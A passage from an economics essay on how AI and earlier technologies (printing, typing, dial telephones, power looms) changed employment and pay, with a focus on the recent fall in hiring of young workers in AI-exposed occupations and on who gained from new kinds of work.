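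Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson et al.'s *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or growing where people mostly work with it. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice.

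Base pay has hardly adjusted. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found almost the reverse, with lower pay in exposed jobs and no detectable change in employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income, so the payroll data could miss part of any fall in total pay. Firms may also find it easier to hire fewer beginners than to cut the pay of people they already employ.

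Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the researchers attribute the earlier part mainly to other causes.

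Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation, since firms often cut hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates cannot easily explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI did so much worse than others. The gap also kept widening well after rates had peaked. In a separate study using government records, Tucker found a 12.4% decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

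Young people's employment in these jobs also fell disproportionately in earlier downturns. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government employment records from 21 states and applied today's exposure ranking to earlier periods. By the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16%, after subtracting the change in other industries and the corresponding difference for older workers. The same calculation gives falls of 15 to 18% after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before generative AI chatbots were available.

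After both recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but during the recent fall their employment seems to have grown slightly. The fall is also larger than is usual outside a downturn. That makes an ordinary slump a less convincing explanation, though it does not show that AI was responsible. In a household survey, Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 12%, but it shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

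### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danes in late 2024 to find out who used AI, and linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation. The respondents worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and included software developers, journalists, marketing staff and office clerks.

They compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT appeared:

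effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

This difference-in-differences estimate removes any constant difference between the two groups, but it is wrong if users' pay would have grown faster anyway.

Users earned about 9% more than similar non-users where employers encouraged AI and 4% more where they didn't, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. The same was probably true of many workers in Krueger's computer study, and of German workers who used pencils. After removing the earlier difference, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used AI every day or reported saving over an hour a day. They also found no significant effect in any single occupation, although these estimates are less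 precise.

Denmark also had fewer young people in several exposed occupations, including software development, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, and the data are consistent with an extra fall in young workers' share of at most 0.33 percentage points at those workplaces. That amounts to at most 0.14 points across all workplaces, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

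### Why the American and Danish results differ

Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in both the United States and Denmark, but the American and Danish findings differ on whether AI explains the fall. One reason may be that the Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. The American gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, as AI agents that carry out longer jobs by themselves became common. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

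The two studies also make different comparisons. Suppose two small firms design websites, and one adopts AI, works faster and takes customers from the other. The adopter keeps hiring beginners, while the other firm stops. AI has reduced hiring at the firm that did not adopt it, but someone comparing the two firms would conclude that adoption is good for beginners. If instead both firms stop hiring because they expect AI to take over the work soon, the comparison finds no effect. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations would pick up the lost hiring in both cases, but also the effects of interest rates and anything else that affects those occupations differently.

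Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such spillovers were large, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not changed their earnings. But the survey went only to people already working in these occupations, so it would have missed graduates who never got a job as a programmer.

Research on American firms is also mixed. Meng and Chen cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that finds slower junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI. They also cite Baird and colleagues, who find that firms that adopted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers.

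Studies that find no effect may also be unable to detect a small one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen report that American workers spent only 4.1 to 6.3% of their hours using AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would have lost about 3.6% of its jobs. Their re-estimate of a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale could not rule out a loss of up to 3.9%. A finding of no clear effect is therefore compatible with employers cutting jobs by the full amount of time saved.

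Savings this small could account for the gap among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers in the ADP sample in 2022. If their share was similar in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall among them equals about 1.4% of all workers in those occupations. Employers could have caused that shortfall by using all their time savings to hire fewer junior workers. This does not show that they did, but it explains how AI could greatly change beginners' prospects while average pay and total employment hardly change.

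A shortage of entry-level jobs in these occupations doesn't have to raise unemployment much, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a different job. That would be consistent with Fairlie and Wu, who found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment in the summer of 2026.

### Work that has gained value

Checking and organising what AI produces has become more common in many jobs. Among Danish workers who used chatbots, 8% had taken on new tasks because of them where employers did nothing to promote AI, compared with about 17% where employers promoted it. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. Software developers gave coding assistants feedback and examples from their projects, and teachers tried to detect AI-written homework. Yet people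 with new tasks did not get larger raises than others. Employers evidently needed the work, but enough people could do it that employers did not have to pay extra.

Anthropic studied its own commercial product, the coding agent Claude Code, and found that sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the subject, although experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing faulty code fell by nearly half. The estimated value of a typical task, based on what clients offered for similar freelance work, rose by about 25%. This suggests that people gave the agent more ambitious jobs, but it does not show that they earned more.

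Demand has risen for some programmers who build AI systems. In Teutloff and colleagues' freelance data, demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled. However, clients in these fields generally wanted fewer novices.

The only clear pay gain in Denmark was among AI users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. They tended to move into better-paid occupations where AI was more useful, and the link between using AI and changing occupation was strongest in IT support, which requires no formal qualification. AI may have helped them do work for which they had little training, as one would expect from simplification. However, most of the workers they were compared with stayed in the same occupation. People often change jobs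 because they have found better pay, so some of these AI users would probably have got a large raise without AI.

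## Where new well-paid work came from and who got it

The tasks that chatbots had created for Danish workers by late 2024 brought no extra pay, but new kinds of work often start small. In the 1900 US census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Ten years later, both answered "Inventor, aeroplane." The Census Bureau added "airplane designer" to its index of job titles another four decades later, when enough people worked in aircraft design.

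Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, used the census index of job titles to trace new work in the United States from 1940 to 2018. People describe their jobs on the census form in their own words. Census staff look up each description in the index, which sorts about 30,000 titles into several hundred broader occupations. If they keep meeting a description that fits no existing title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared each edition with the one before to find new titles, then removed those that were only rewordings. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already there.

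The Census Bureau added "fingernail technician" to its index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. People worked on others' nails long before 2000, but the trade was too small to list. Solar electricians do an old job that now requires some new knowledge. The index therefore shows when a speciality became common, which can be long after someone first practised it. It cannot show which kinds of work have died out, because the Bureau rarely removes old titles.

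### How much work is new

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties added to the Census Bureau's index of occupations after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

Many of the 60% of Americans counted as doing work that is new since 1940 do a version of an old job, as solar electricians do. The researchers describe new work as mostly new expertise within existing activities, or a niche that has grown, "rather than a fundamentally new human endeavor."

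The 60% is also not a count of people. The Census Bureau does not publish the number of workers with each title, so the researchers estimated it for each broad occupation:

workers in new specialities = (new titles / all titles) × workers in the occupation

Suppose the index lists 40 kinds of electrician, 10 of them new. The formula then counts a quarter of all electricians as doing new work, even if nearly all of them still wire houses. In the full 1940 census records, which are now public, occupations with a larger share of new titles had more people in new work, but the number of people rose less than proportionally with the share of new titles.

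The same team later used what individual workers had written on recent census surveys to count new work directly. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had job titles introduced since 1970, whereas the formula would have put the share at about a third. If the formula overstated new work since 1940 by the same proportion, the true share would be nearer a third than 60%. The error may be smaller for older titles, which have had longer to attract workers. The direct count could also be too low, because a solar electrician who writes only "electrician" on the form is counted as doing old work.

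### From the middle of the pay scale to the ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new specialities appeared in much the same occupations where people already worked, including many middle-paid factory and office jobs. Typing, secretarial, bookkeeping and mechanics' jobs quickly gained new titles and workers. After 1980, new work slowed sharply in these occupations and grew instead in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

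The direct counts show the same change. In 1950, more than four in ten people doing new work were in production or clerical jobs. In 2011–2023, more than four in ten were in professional or managerial jobs.

Education largely determined whether people moved into higher-paid or lower-paid work. For college graduates, new professional work fully offset the loss of new middle-paid work. For people without a college education, most of the new work that replaced it was in health and personal services, which usually pay less. A factory worker's son who left school at 18 could still find new kinds of work in the 1990s, but it was less likely to pay a middle-class wage than the new work his father had found.

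### Inventions that create jobs and inventions that replace workers

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of each occupation. They separated automation from augmentation, which improves or extends what an occupation produces.

The researchers used the job titles in the census index to describe what each occupation produces, and they counted patents that resembled those titles as augmentation. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails resembles the title "fingernail technician," so it counts as augmentation for the broader occupation, personal appearance workers. A patent for more efficient solar power conversion counts as augmentation for electrical engineers, the group in which the index places solar electricians. To identify automation, the researchers compared patents with descriptions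 of workers' tasks from old government guides to occupations. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembles the tasks of laundry workers, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing resembles those of mail handlers, so both count as automation.

The researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning, much as Autor and Thompson did for tasks. They kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade and gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

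One patent can count as augmentation for one occupation and automation for another. For example, a patented method for storing confidential information expanded what computer scientists could offer and took over work from billing clerks. Augmentation and automation patents also tend to affect the same occupations, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some of this overlap may come from misclassified patents.

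The researchers then related the number of new titles in each occupation and decade to both kinds of patent:

ln(expected new titles) = β₁ × ln(augmentation patents) + β₂ × ln(automation patents) + controls

An occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new job titles over the decade, after controlling for factors including the occupation's size and the decade. Automation patents made no detectable difference once the equation included augmentation patents.

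The researchers used job titles both to identify augmentation patents and to measure new work, so their findings could be circular. They repeated the matching without the new titles and got similar results.

### Testing cause and effect

A more serious problem is that growing demand could produce both the patents and the new job titles. If people start spending more on solar power, inventors will work on solar panels and builders will hire solar electricians, even if the inventions do nothing to create the jobs.

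Autor and colleagues therefore looked for inventions that came from earlier scientific and technical breakthroughs. They defined breakthroughs as patents whose text was unlike that of patents from the previous five years but similar to that of patents from the next ten, and took the top 10% in each decade. Fields of technology that had breakthroughs produced more patents 20 years later. Patenting in those fields had not been unusually high before the breakthroughs, so the extra patents probably did not come from an existing boom.

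The test uses only the differences in patenting that these old breakthroughs predict. It again found that 10% more augmentation patents led to about 2% more new titles, and that automation patents had no clear effect. This is good evidence that some inventions create new work. But the test relies on the assumption that a breakthrough affects an occupation 20 years later only through the patents that followed it. The transistor, for example, might have raised demand for electrical engineers for decades even if nobody had patented anything further.

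The same method shows that doubling the augmentation patents that affect an occupation raised its employment by about 2.5% over a decade compared with other occupations in the same industry. Doubling automation patents lowered it by about 3%. The table shows how the effects changed over time, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect over a decade of 10% more patents | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
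| Augmentation, on new titles | +2.6% (0.4) | +1.4% (0.2) |
| Augmentation, on jobs | +0.21% (0.04) | +0.08% (0.02) |
| Automation, on jobs | −0.03% (0.06) | −0.20% (0.05) |
| Augmentation, on jobs (breakthrough test) | +0.52% (0.24) | +0.28% (0.09) |
| Automation, on jobs (breakthrough test) | −0.28% (0.30) | −0.51% (0.09) |

Since 1980, automation seems to have become more damaging to employment, while augmentation has created fewer jobs per patent. The simpler estimates show this change clearly. The breakthrough estimates show it too, but they are so imprecise for the earlier period that it could be due to chance. The researchers also warn that their patent measures are too new to settle whether automation is speeding up. Even so, both the job counts and the new job titles suggest the balance has become less favourable to workers.

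### Spending on services

New work can also appear in occupations that no invention has changed. When machines make goods cheaper, buyers can spend more on other things, including services that machines have done little to speed up. A haircut takes about as long as it did 70 years ago. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that such services get more expensive relative to goods, and that a growing share of workers can end up providing them.

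Suppose a town has 100 workers, 50 making goods and 50 providing services. New machines then double what each factory worker makes. If people keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, factory jobs fall by a third to 33, service jobs rise to 67, and the town produces a third more of both goods and services.

The result depends on how people respond to the lower price of goods. If workers earn the same in both sectors and started out evenly divided between them, then

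service workers / factory workers = A^(1 − η)

Here A is how many times factory productivity has grown relative to service productivity, and η measures how readily people switch from services to goods when goods become relatively cheaper. In the example, A is 2 and η is 0, so there are two service workers for each factory worker. If η were 1, nobody would need to change jobs. If it were 2, people would buy so many more goods that factories would gain workers. The formula leaves out the effect of higher incomes. Richer families tend to spend a larger share of their money on things like health care and restaurant meals, which moves more work into services.

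Pay in services rises too, even if each nurse looks after no more patients than before, because hospitals have to compete with factories for staff. But this only keeps service pay in line with other pay. A service job pays a premium only if few people can do it, so demand for waiters may create many jobs, none of them well paid.

In the new-work study, Autor and colleagues tested whether changes in demand create new work, but not what happens when goods get cheaper. Older and younger people buy different things, so they used changes in the age of the population to predict demand for each occupation. Where predicted demand rose by 10%, new job titles appeared about 1.5% faster. This helps explain new specialities among housekeepers, waiters, food preparation workers and practical nurses, few of which came from new technology.

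Falling demand had the opposite effect. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it hit hardest, which had not been falling behind in the previous 20 years. American families also saved money on the imports and could spend it elsewhere, but comparing more and less exposed occupations would not show how much new work that spending created.

### Who does new work

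People in new work are younger and better educated than other workers, even within the same occupation and industry. In 2011–2023, someone with an advanced degree was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than an otherwise similar high-school graduate. According to Autor and colleagues, people under 30 were the most likely to have such jobs, and people aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. This is probably because younger and more educated people can learn new specialities more easily, and younger people also have longer to benefit from them.

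New work paid about 17% more than old work on average, mostly because it appeared in better-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8%. It was 3.9% for jobs linked to new technology, such as database administrator, and 1.0% for others, such as conference planner. Some of the premium may reflect workers' ability rather than the work itself, as with the pencil users in Germany.

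The premium is also smaller for older specialities. Technology-linked jobs that entered the index between 2000 and 2018 paid about 10% more than comparable old work. Those from 1980 to 2000 paid 4% more, and those from the 1970s paid nothing extra. We would expect this pattern if new work pays well because few people have the expertise, and more people acquire it over time. But the comparison is between different jobs in the same years, not the same jobs as they age, so the newest jobs might pay more for reasons unrelated to being new.

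People who already do new work are more likely than others to get more of it. Of Americans in new work in 1940, 19% were also in new work in 1950, compared with 7% of everyone else. Many of that 19% had moved to an even newer speciality. This resembles what happened after printing arrived, when pay rose for professors but not for copyists.

Local people can benefit when new work is created where they live. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in places that had not been major manufacturing centres. By 1950, people who had lived in those counties since before the war were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work than similar people elsewhere. The gain was small compared with an average of about 7%, but the new jobs were mostly linked to new technology, and such jobs tend to pay better.

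### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

None of this shows what happens to people whose own jobs disappear. The best evidence on that comes from American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young women, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years, mechanical switches replaced operators for local calls on more than half of the American network, and customers dialed those calls themselves.

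Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T took nearly a century to automate the operators' work across the country, partly because so much else in the company depended on them. In any one city, though, the change was sudden. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939.

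Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to estimate how automation affected operators. They traced women who were operators in the 1920 or 1930 census to the census ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website to find those who had changed their names on marrying. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, then compared how large those differences were in cities that got dial and in other cities.

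The table covers towns and cities of up to 100,000 people. The second column shows, for cities that did not get dial, how much more likely operators were than similar women to be working as operators ten years later. The other columns show how dial changed operators' outcomes.

| Age at first census | Still an operator, without dial | Effect on still being an operator | Effect on having any job | Effect on pay level of occupation |
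|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | +17 points | −5 points | −4 points | −6% |
| 21–25 | +25 points | −7 points | −3 points (not significant) | −6% |
| 26 and over | +40 points | −14 points | −7 points | −4% |
| All | +25 points | −9 points | −4 points | −5% |

Older operators lost the most. Many younger operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry, but older operators were more likely to have made the job a career. About half of the older women who lost their jobs were not working a decade later. Those who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Few found other work in the telephone industry or on a private company's switchboard.

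The pay column probably misses part of the loss. The census did not record wages before 1940, so each woman's figure is the median pay of women in her occupation that year. An operator who became the worst-paid typist in an office would appear to earn as much as any other typist. The column also leaves out everyone who had stopped working.

A government survey from the time found that of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 51 had work again a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Others had gone into shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

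Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80% almost at once, which removed about 2% of all jobs for American-born white women of that age. Because operators changed jobs often, as many as 10 to 15% of young women may have lost a possible first job. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which often paid less.

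Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages had to fall much for this to happen, although wage records from the period are limited. Cheaper telephone calls do not seem to have created the extra jobs either. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The researchers think that employers found new uses for young women once so many were available, much as Norwegian firms changed their technology when more graduates arrived.

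The new typists were also lucky that public high schools taught typing for free when they were growing up, and that offices were expanding. The lost jobs were harder to replace in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

### How long the handloom weavers waited

English handloom weavers first gained from automation and then lost their trade to it. In the 1770s and 1780s, factories began to spin cotton by machine and yarn became cheap. Weavers still worked by hand at home, so there was suddenly far more yarn for them to turn into cloth. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, worked out their weekly income from the price of cloth:

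weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

A good weaver made about 61 yards a week, or just over two pieces. If a piece sold for 200 pence and everything except weaving cost 100, the weaver would earn about 210 pence a week. If yarn became cheaper and the price of cloth didn't change, all the savings could go to the weaver. But if the price of cloth fell by a quarter and other costs stayed the same, the weaver's income would halve.

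A weaver and a building labourer earned about the same in 1768. From the late 1790s, weavers earned more than labourers for about 20 years, and their number grew to nearly 250,000. Allen argues that this prosperity hastened the end of the trade, because weavers' high wages gave inventors a reason to replace them. The first profitable power loom, patented in 1803, wove only about half as fast as a good weaver. It still made money because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women at lower wages, and had a new machine that prepared the yarn so that one weaver and an assistant could run two looms. By 1836 power looms were about three times as fast as the 1803 model.

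Weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. They went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less. These figures are not adjusted for prices, which also fell after the wars with France ended in 1815, so weavers' purchasing power fell less than their pay.

This early fall probably had more to do with the large number of people who had taken up weaving, and with the slump after the war, than with power looms, which only a few firms had before 1820. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. Allen dates the real collapse in weavers' earnings to the 1820s, and their numbers collapsed soon afterwards.

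Weavers also had few other jobs to go to, because the new weaving factories needed fewer people and often hired women. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, regard the fall in weavers' wages as beyond dispute, although historians still argue about British wages in general. As Mill described, some weavers stayed at their looms as long as they could survive on the work.

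Hand spinners had lost their work a generation earlier. Knowable Magazine reports that many of them moved into weaving while it was booming. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, think the end of hand spinning may have been even more brutal than the long decline of weaving. Both accounts could be true, because women all over England spun wool and flax as well as cotton in cottages, while the boom in cotton weaving was mostly in the north-west.

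Handloom weaving itself does not seem to have recovered. Brown (1990) finds that living standards for cotton workers in north-west England, including handloom workers, improved only in the 1840s. Factory workers' wages had risen somewhat earlier, but high rents and poor sanitation in the mill towns offset part of the gain.

Acemoglu and Johnson quote three economic historians who write that, by many estimates, wages for British labourers in general took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity. A weaver who was 25 in 1806, when the trade still paid well, would have been about 60 when living standards in the industry began to improve.

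## What the cases share and where they differ

Handloom weaving disappeared as a trade, but many skills that became common did not, and some kept paying well. The table compares six cases.

| Skill | How it became common | How long it took | Relative pay | Employment | What gained value | Did the same people gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books | Printing | About 50 years | Probably fell sharply | Collapsed after 1470 | University teaching, especially science | Mostly not; a few moved into printing |
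| Reading and writing | Schools | About 150 years in England | Clerks' lead fell, steeply in Asia and Africa | Clerical work grew | Harder reading, numeracy | New learners did; established clerks probably lost part of their lead |
| Shorthand and typing | High schools, then word processors and speech recognition | About 40 years, then another 40 or so | Office workers' lead shrank by 1930; typists' pay has since kept up with prices | Grew until 1930; typists' jobs collapsed after 2000 | Certified court records, captioning | Young women did; nobody has followed the typists who left |
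| Bookkeeping, stock-keeping, taxi driving | Computers, satellite navigation, ride-hailing | About 40 years | Rose for bookkeepers, fell for stock clerks, slipped for drivers | Fell for bookkeepers, rose for the other two | Sorting out accounts that disagree | Some bookkeepers probably did; salaried taxi drivers lost |
| University degrees | More people studied | About a century | Fell until 1950, then recovered | Grew | Postgraduate and technical study | Often; older graduates gained in Norway's college towns |
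| Programming, translation, prose | Language models | A few years so far | Translators' fell; programmers' base pay has hardly moved | Fewer translators and young programmers | Experience, building AI systems | Experienced programmers kept their jobs; beginners lost openings |

The durations are rough because they depend on the start date. Hand copying of books took 50 years to die out counting from Gutenberg's first press, but 30 counting from when printing spread across Europe. The evidence for the pay column is also uneven, since wage records exist for clerks and graduates, but historians have to infer copyists' losses from book prices.

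### When the premium fell, held or rose

In their study of new work, Autor and colleagues write that expertise earns a reward only if it is both scarce and needed to produce something people will pay for. A skill can lose its premium if either condition stops holding. Schools made the ability to write common at a time when offices needed more writing than ever. Copyists did not become more common after the printing press arrived, but booksellers no longer needed them.

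Where schooling made a skill common, the wage premium depended on how fast demand grew relative to supply. American high schools produced graduates faster than offices could hire them at the old pay, whereas the supply of college graduates fell behind demand after 1980. Demand for books also grew, but printers met it, so the copyists did not benefit.

When a machine takes over only part of a job, the outcome depends on which part. Autor and Thompson explain that pay for bookkeepers and stock clerks moved in opposite directions because bookkeepers kept the difficult tasks and stock clerks lost them. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with task descriptions for American census occupations from 1850 onwards to measure how exposed each occupation's tasks were to new inventions. Employment fell in occupations whose tasks were more exposed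 on average. For the same average exposure, employment held up better where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. For example, a tool that files expense claims leaves an academic economist more time for economics, whereas automatic telephone exchanges left operators with little else to do.

These two explanations can conflict when a job loses a few easy tasks. In Autor and Thompson's model, employment should fall because fewer people qualify for the remaining work. In Liu and colleagues' model, it can rise because each worker becomes more productive. Bookkeeping fits Autor and Thompson's model better, though employment may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping.

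The kind of work that machines replace has also changed. Liu and colleagues found that inventions related to manual tasks were consistently followed by job losses. Inventions related to cognitive tasks were followed by job gains before the computer era, but by losses after the 1960s. That fits what happened in offices, where clerical jobs boomed as typewriters spread and typists disappeared as word processors came in. Inventions related to dealing with people had no clear link to employment.

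A skill can also keep its premium if it stays hard to acquire and the new technology makes it more useful. Professors gained from cheap books in this way, because becoming a professor still took years of study. Licensing rules kept court reporters scarce.

University degrees may have kept their value because new technology kept renewing the need for them. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers, and that this advantage fades as each technology becomes standard. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), they traced 6,259 technologies through patents and 300 million job advertisements. About 57% of jobs involving a brand-new technology required a degree, compared with 34% for a technology that was 80 years old. Between 25 and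 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. The college premium followed roughly the same pattern, rising and then levelling off.

Someone who learned shorthand in 1900 knew one way of recording speech, and once thousands of others knew it too, nothing made it scarce again. On this theory, a degree differs because it shows that someone can learn whatever skills are needed next.

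The theory explains only part of the premium. An earlier draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), attributes about a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980 to the faster arrival of new technologies. It estimates each advertised job's need for a degree from the share of graduates in that occupation, because few advertisements stated a requirement clearly. Some of those graduates may have been doing work that did not need a degree.

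Technology does not always favour educated workers. Lumen Learning's *Technology and the Wage Gap*, a textbook chapter, summarises Acemoglu's explanation of why earlier machines often replaced skilled workers. Migration from the countryside and Ireland had filled English cities with unskilled workers, which made it profitable to use machines they could operate. Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to the later growth in the number of graduates.

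Six cases are too few to test these conditions separately, especially since several changed at once. Taxi drivers' street knowledge lost its value at about the same time as the drivers lost the protection of licence limits. The scarce complement is also easier to identify after seeing whose pay rose. A bookseller in 1470 could reasonably have expected printing to make university lecturers less valuable, since students could read the textbook at home.

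### Did a better skill replace the lost one?

There is good evidence that the economy found new activities worth paying for after a scarce skill became common, mixed evidence that workers as a whole gained, and weak evidence that the displaced workers themselves gained. People often assume that a lost skill makes way for a better one, as in the story that printing freed scribes to become authors, but this can mean any of these three claims.

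All five older cases support the claim about new activities. Demand for science teaching grew after printing, clerical work expanded as literacy spread, and computers brought many new technical specialities. The figures for bootmaking are unusually precise. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, who used English census records from 1851 to 1911. As machines took over, 152,000 jobs for traditional bootmakers disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Programming and prose have produced some new tasks since 2022, but it is too early to say how much well-paid work will follow.

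Literacy, office skills and degrees best support the claim that workers as a whole gained. Real wages rose substantially in the decades when they spread, although other improvements in technology contributed. The evidence from printing is weaker. Books became cheaper, but unskilled Italian labourers earned less relative to craftsmen in the late sixteenth century than they had before the press.

Workers can earn more even if automation reduces their share of what the economy produces. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and workers receive 65% of it, or $65,000 each. If automation raises output to $115,000 and cuts their share to 60%, they receive $69,000. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this kind of change accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimate depends on a model of a competitive economy, since nobody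 can observe what wages would have been otherwise. It also concerns average pay, which can rise while many people lose income.

None of the six cases clearly shows that displaced workers gained. Peter Schöffer prospered as a printer, but most copyists lacked his advantages. Older graduates in Norway's new college towns gained when their qualification became more common, but they had not been displaced. Telephone operators, handloom weavers and ironworkers in nineteenth-century Sweden generally did worse after losing their work. *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant, 2022) found that displaced ironworkers ended up in occupations that paid about 10% less than those of ironworkers who were not displaced.

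A technology can benefit an occupation while harming people already in it. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues linked American patents to records of individual workers' earnings. Labour-saving inventions predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all kinds of workers. Inventions that augmented workers raised an occupation's employment and total pay, but still predicted losses for older or highly paid workers, perhaps because they were experts in methods that the inventions made obsolete.

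Autor and colleagues found that Americans who did new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than otherwise similar people, even after allowing for whether they were still doing new work. This advantage is small and may partly reflect their abilities.

### How much did displaced workers lose?

The most complete modern evidence suggests that the average loss of earnings can be small. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) follows Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013, using American occupational handbooks to identify occupations that had since lost at least a quarter of their jobs. Over the whole period, workers who started in those occupations earned 5% less than similar people in other occupations, and 2% less than similar people in similar occupations and industries.

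The lowest-paid third within each declining occupation lost 8 to 11%. Edin and colleagues think that people who would do well in another occupation can move into it more easily than weaker workers can. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

Median real wages in Sweden grew by around 1.8% a year, or about 65% over 28 years, so many people in declining occupations probably earned more in 2013 than in 1985, even though they fell behind similar workers. That does not mean they gained from the decline of their occupation. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, although the researchers found similarly modest, if less precisely estimated, losses in the United States.

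Some occupations shrink as older workers retire, so few people lose a job. Vipond found that English bootmakers were rarely displaced, and that the traditional trade declined mainly because young men stopped entering it. Some of these young men probably found better work, but we can't tell from the census what they would have earned as bootmakers. Young American programmers have recently faced a similar change.

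Liu and colleagues followed age groups through successive censuses in the United States and found that technology also reduced employment among people already in exposed occupations, especially at older ages, so this was not the usual pattern there. The bootmakers may have been lucky that their trade declined slowly enough for them to finish their careers.

### The skills that people remember

Humphries and Schneider observe in *Stranded spinsters* (2018) that discussions of automation usually mention handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators but not hand spinners. Yet hand spinning was the largest manufacturing occupation in Britain before the factories. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that it employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. By 1851, less than 1% of the population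 worked directly on the textile machines that had replaced them, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

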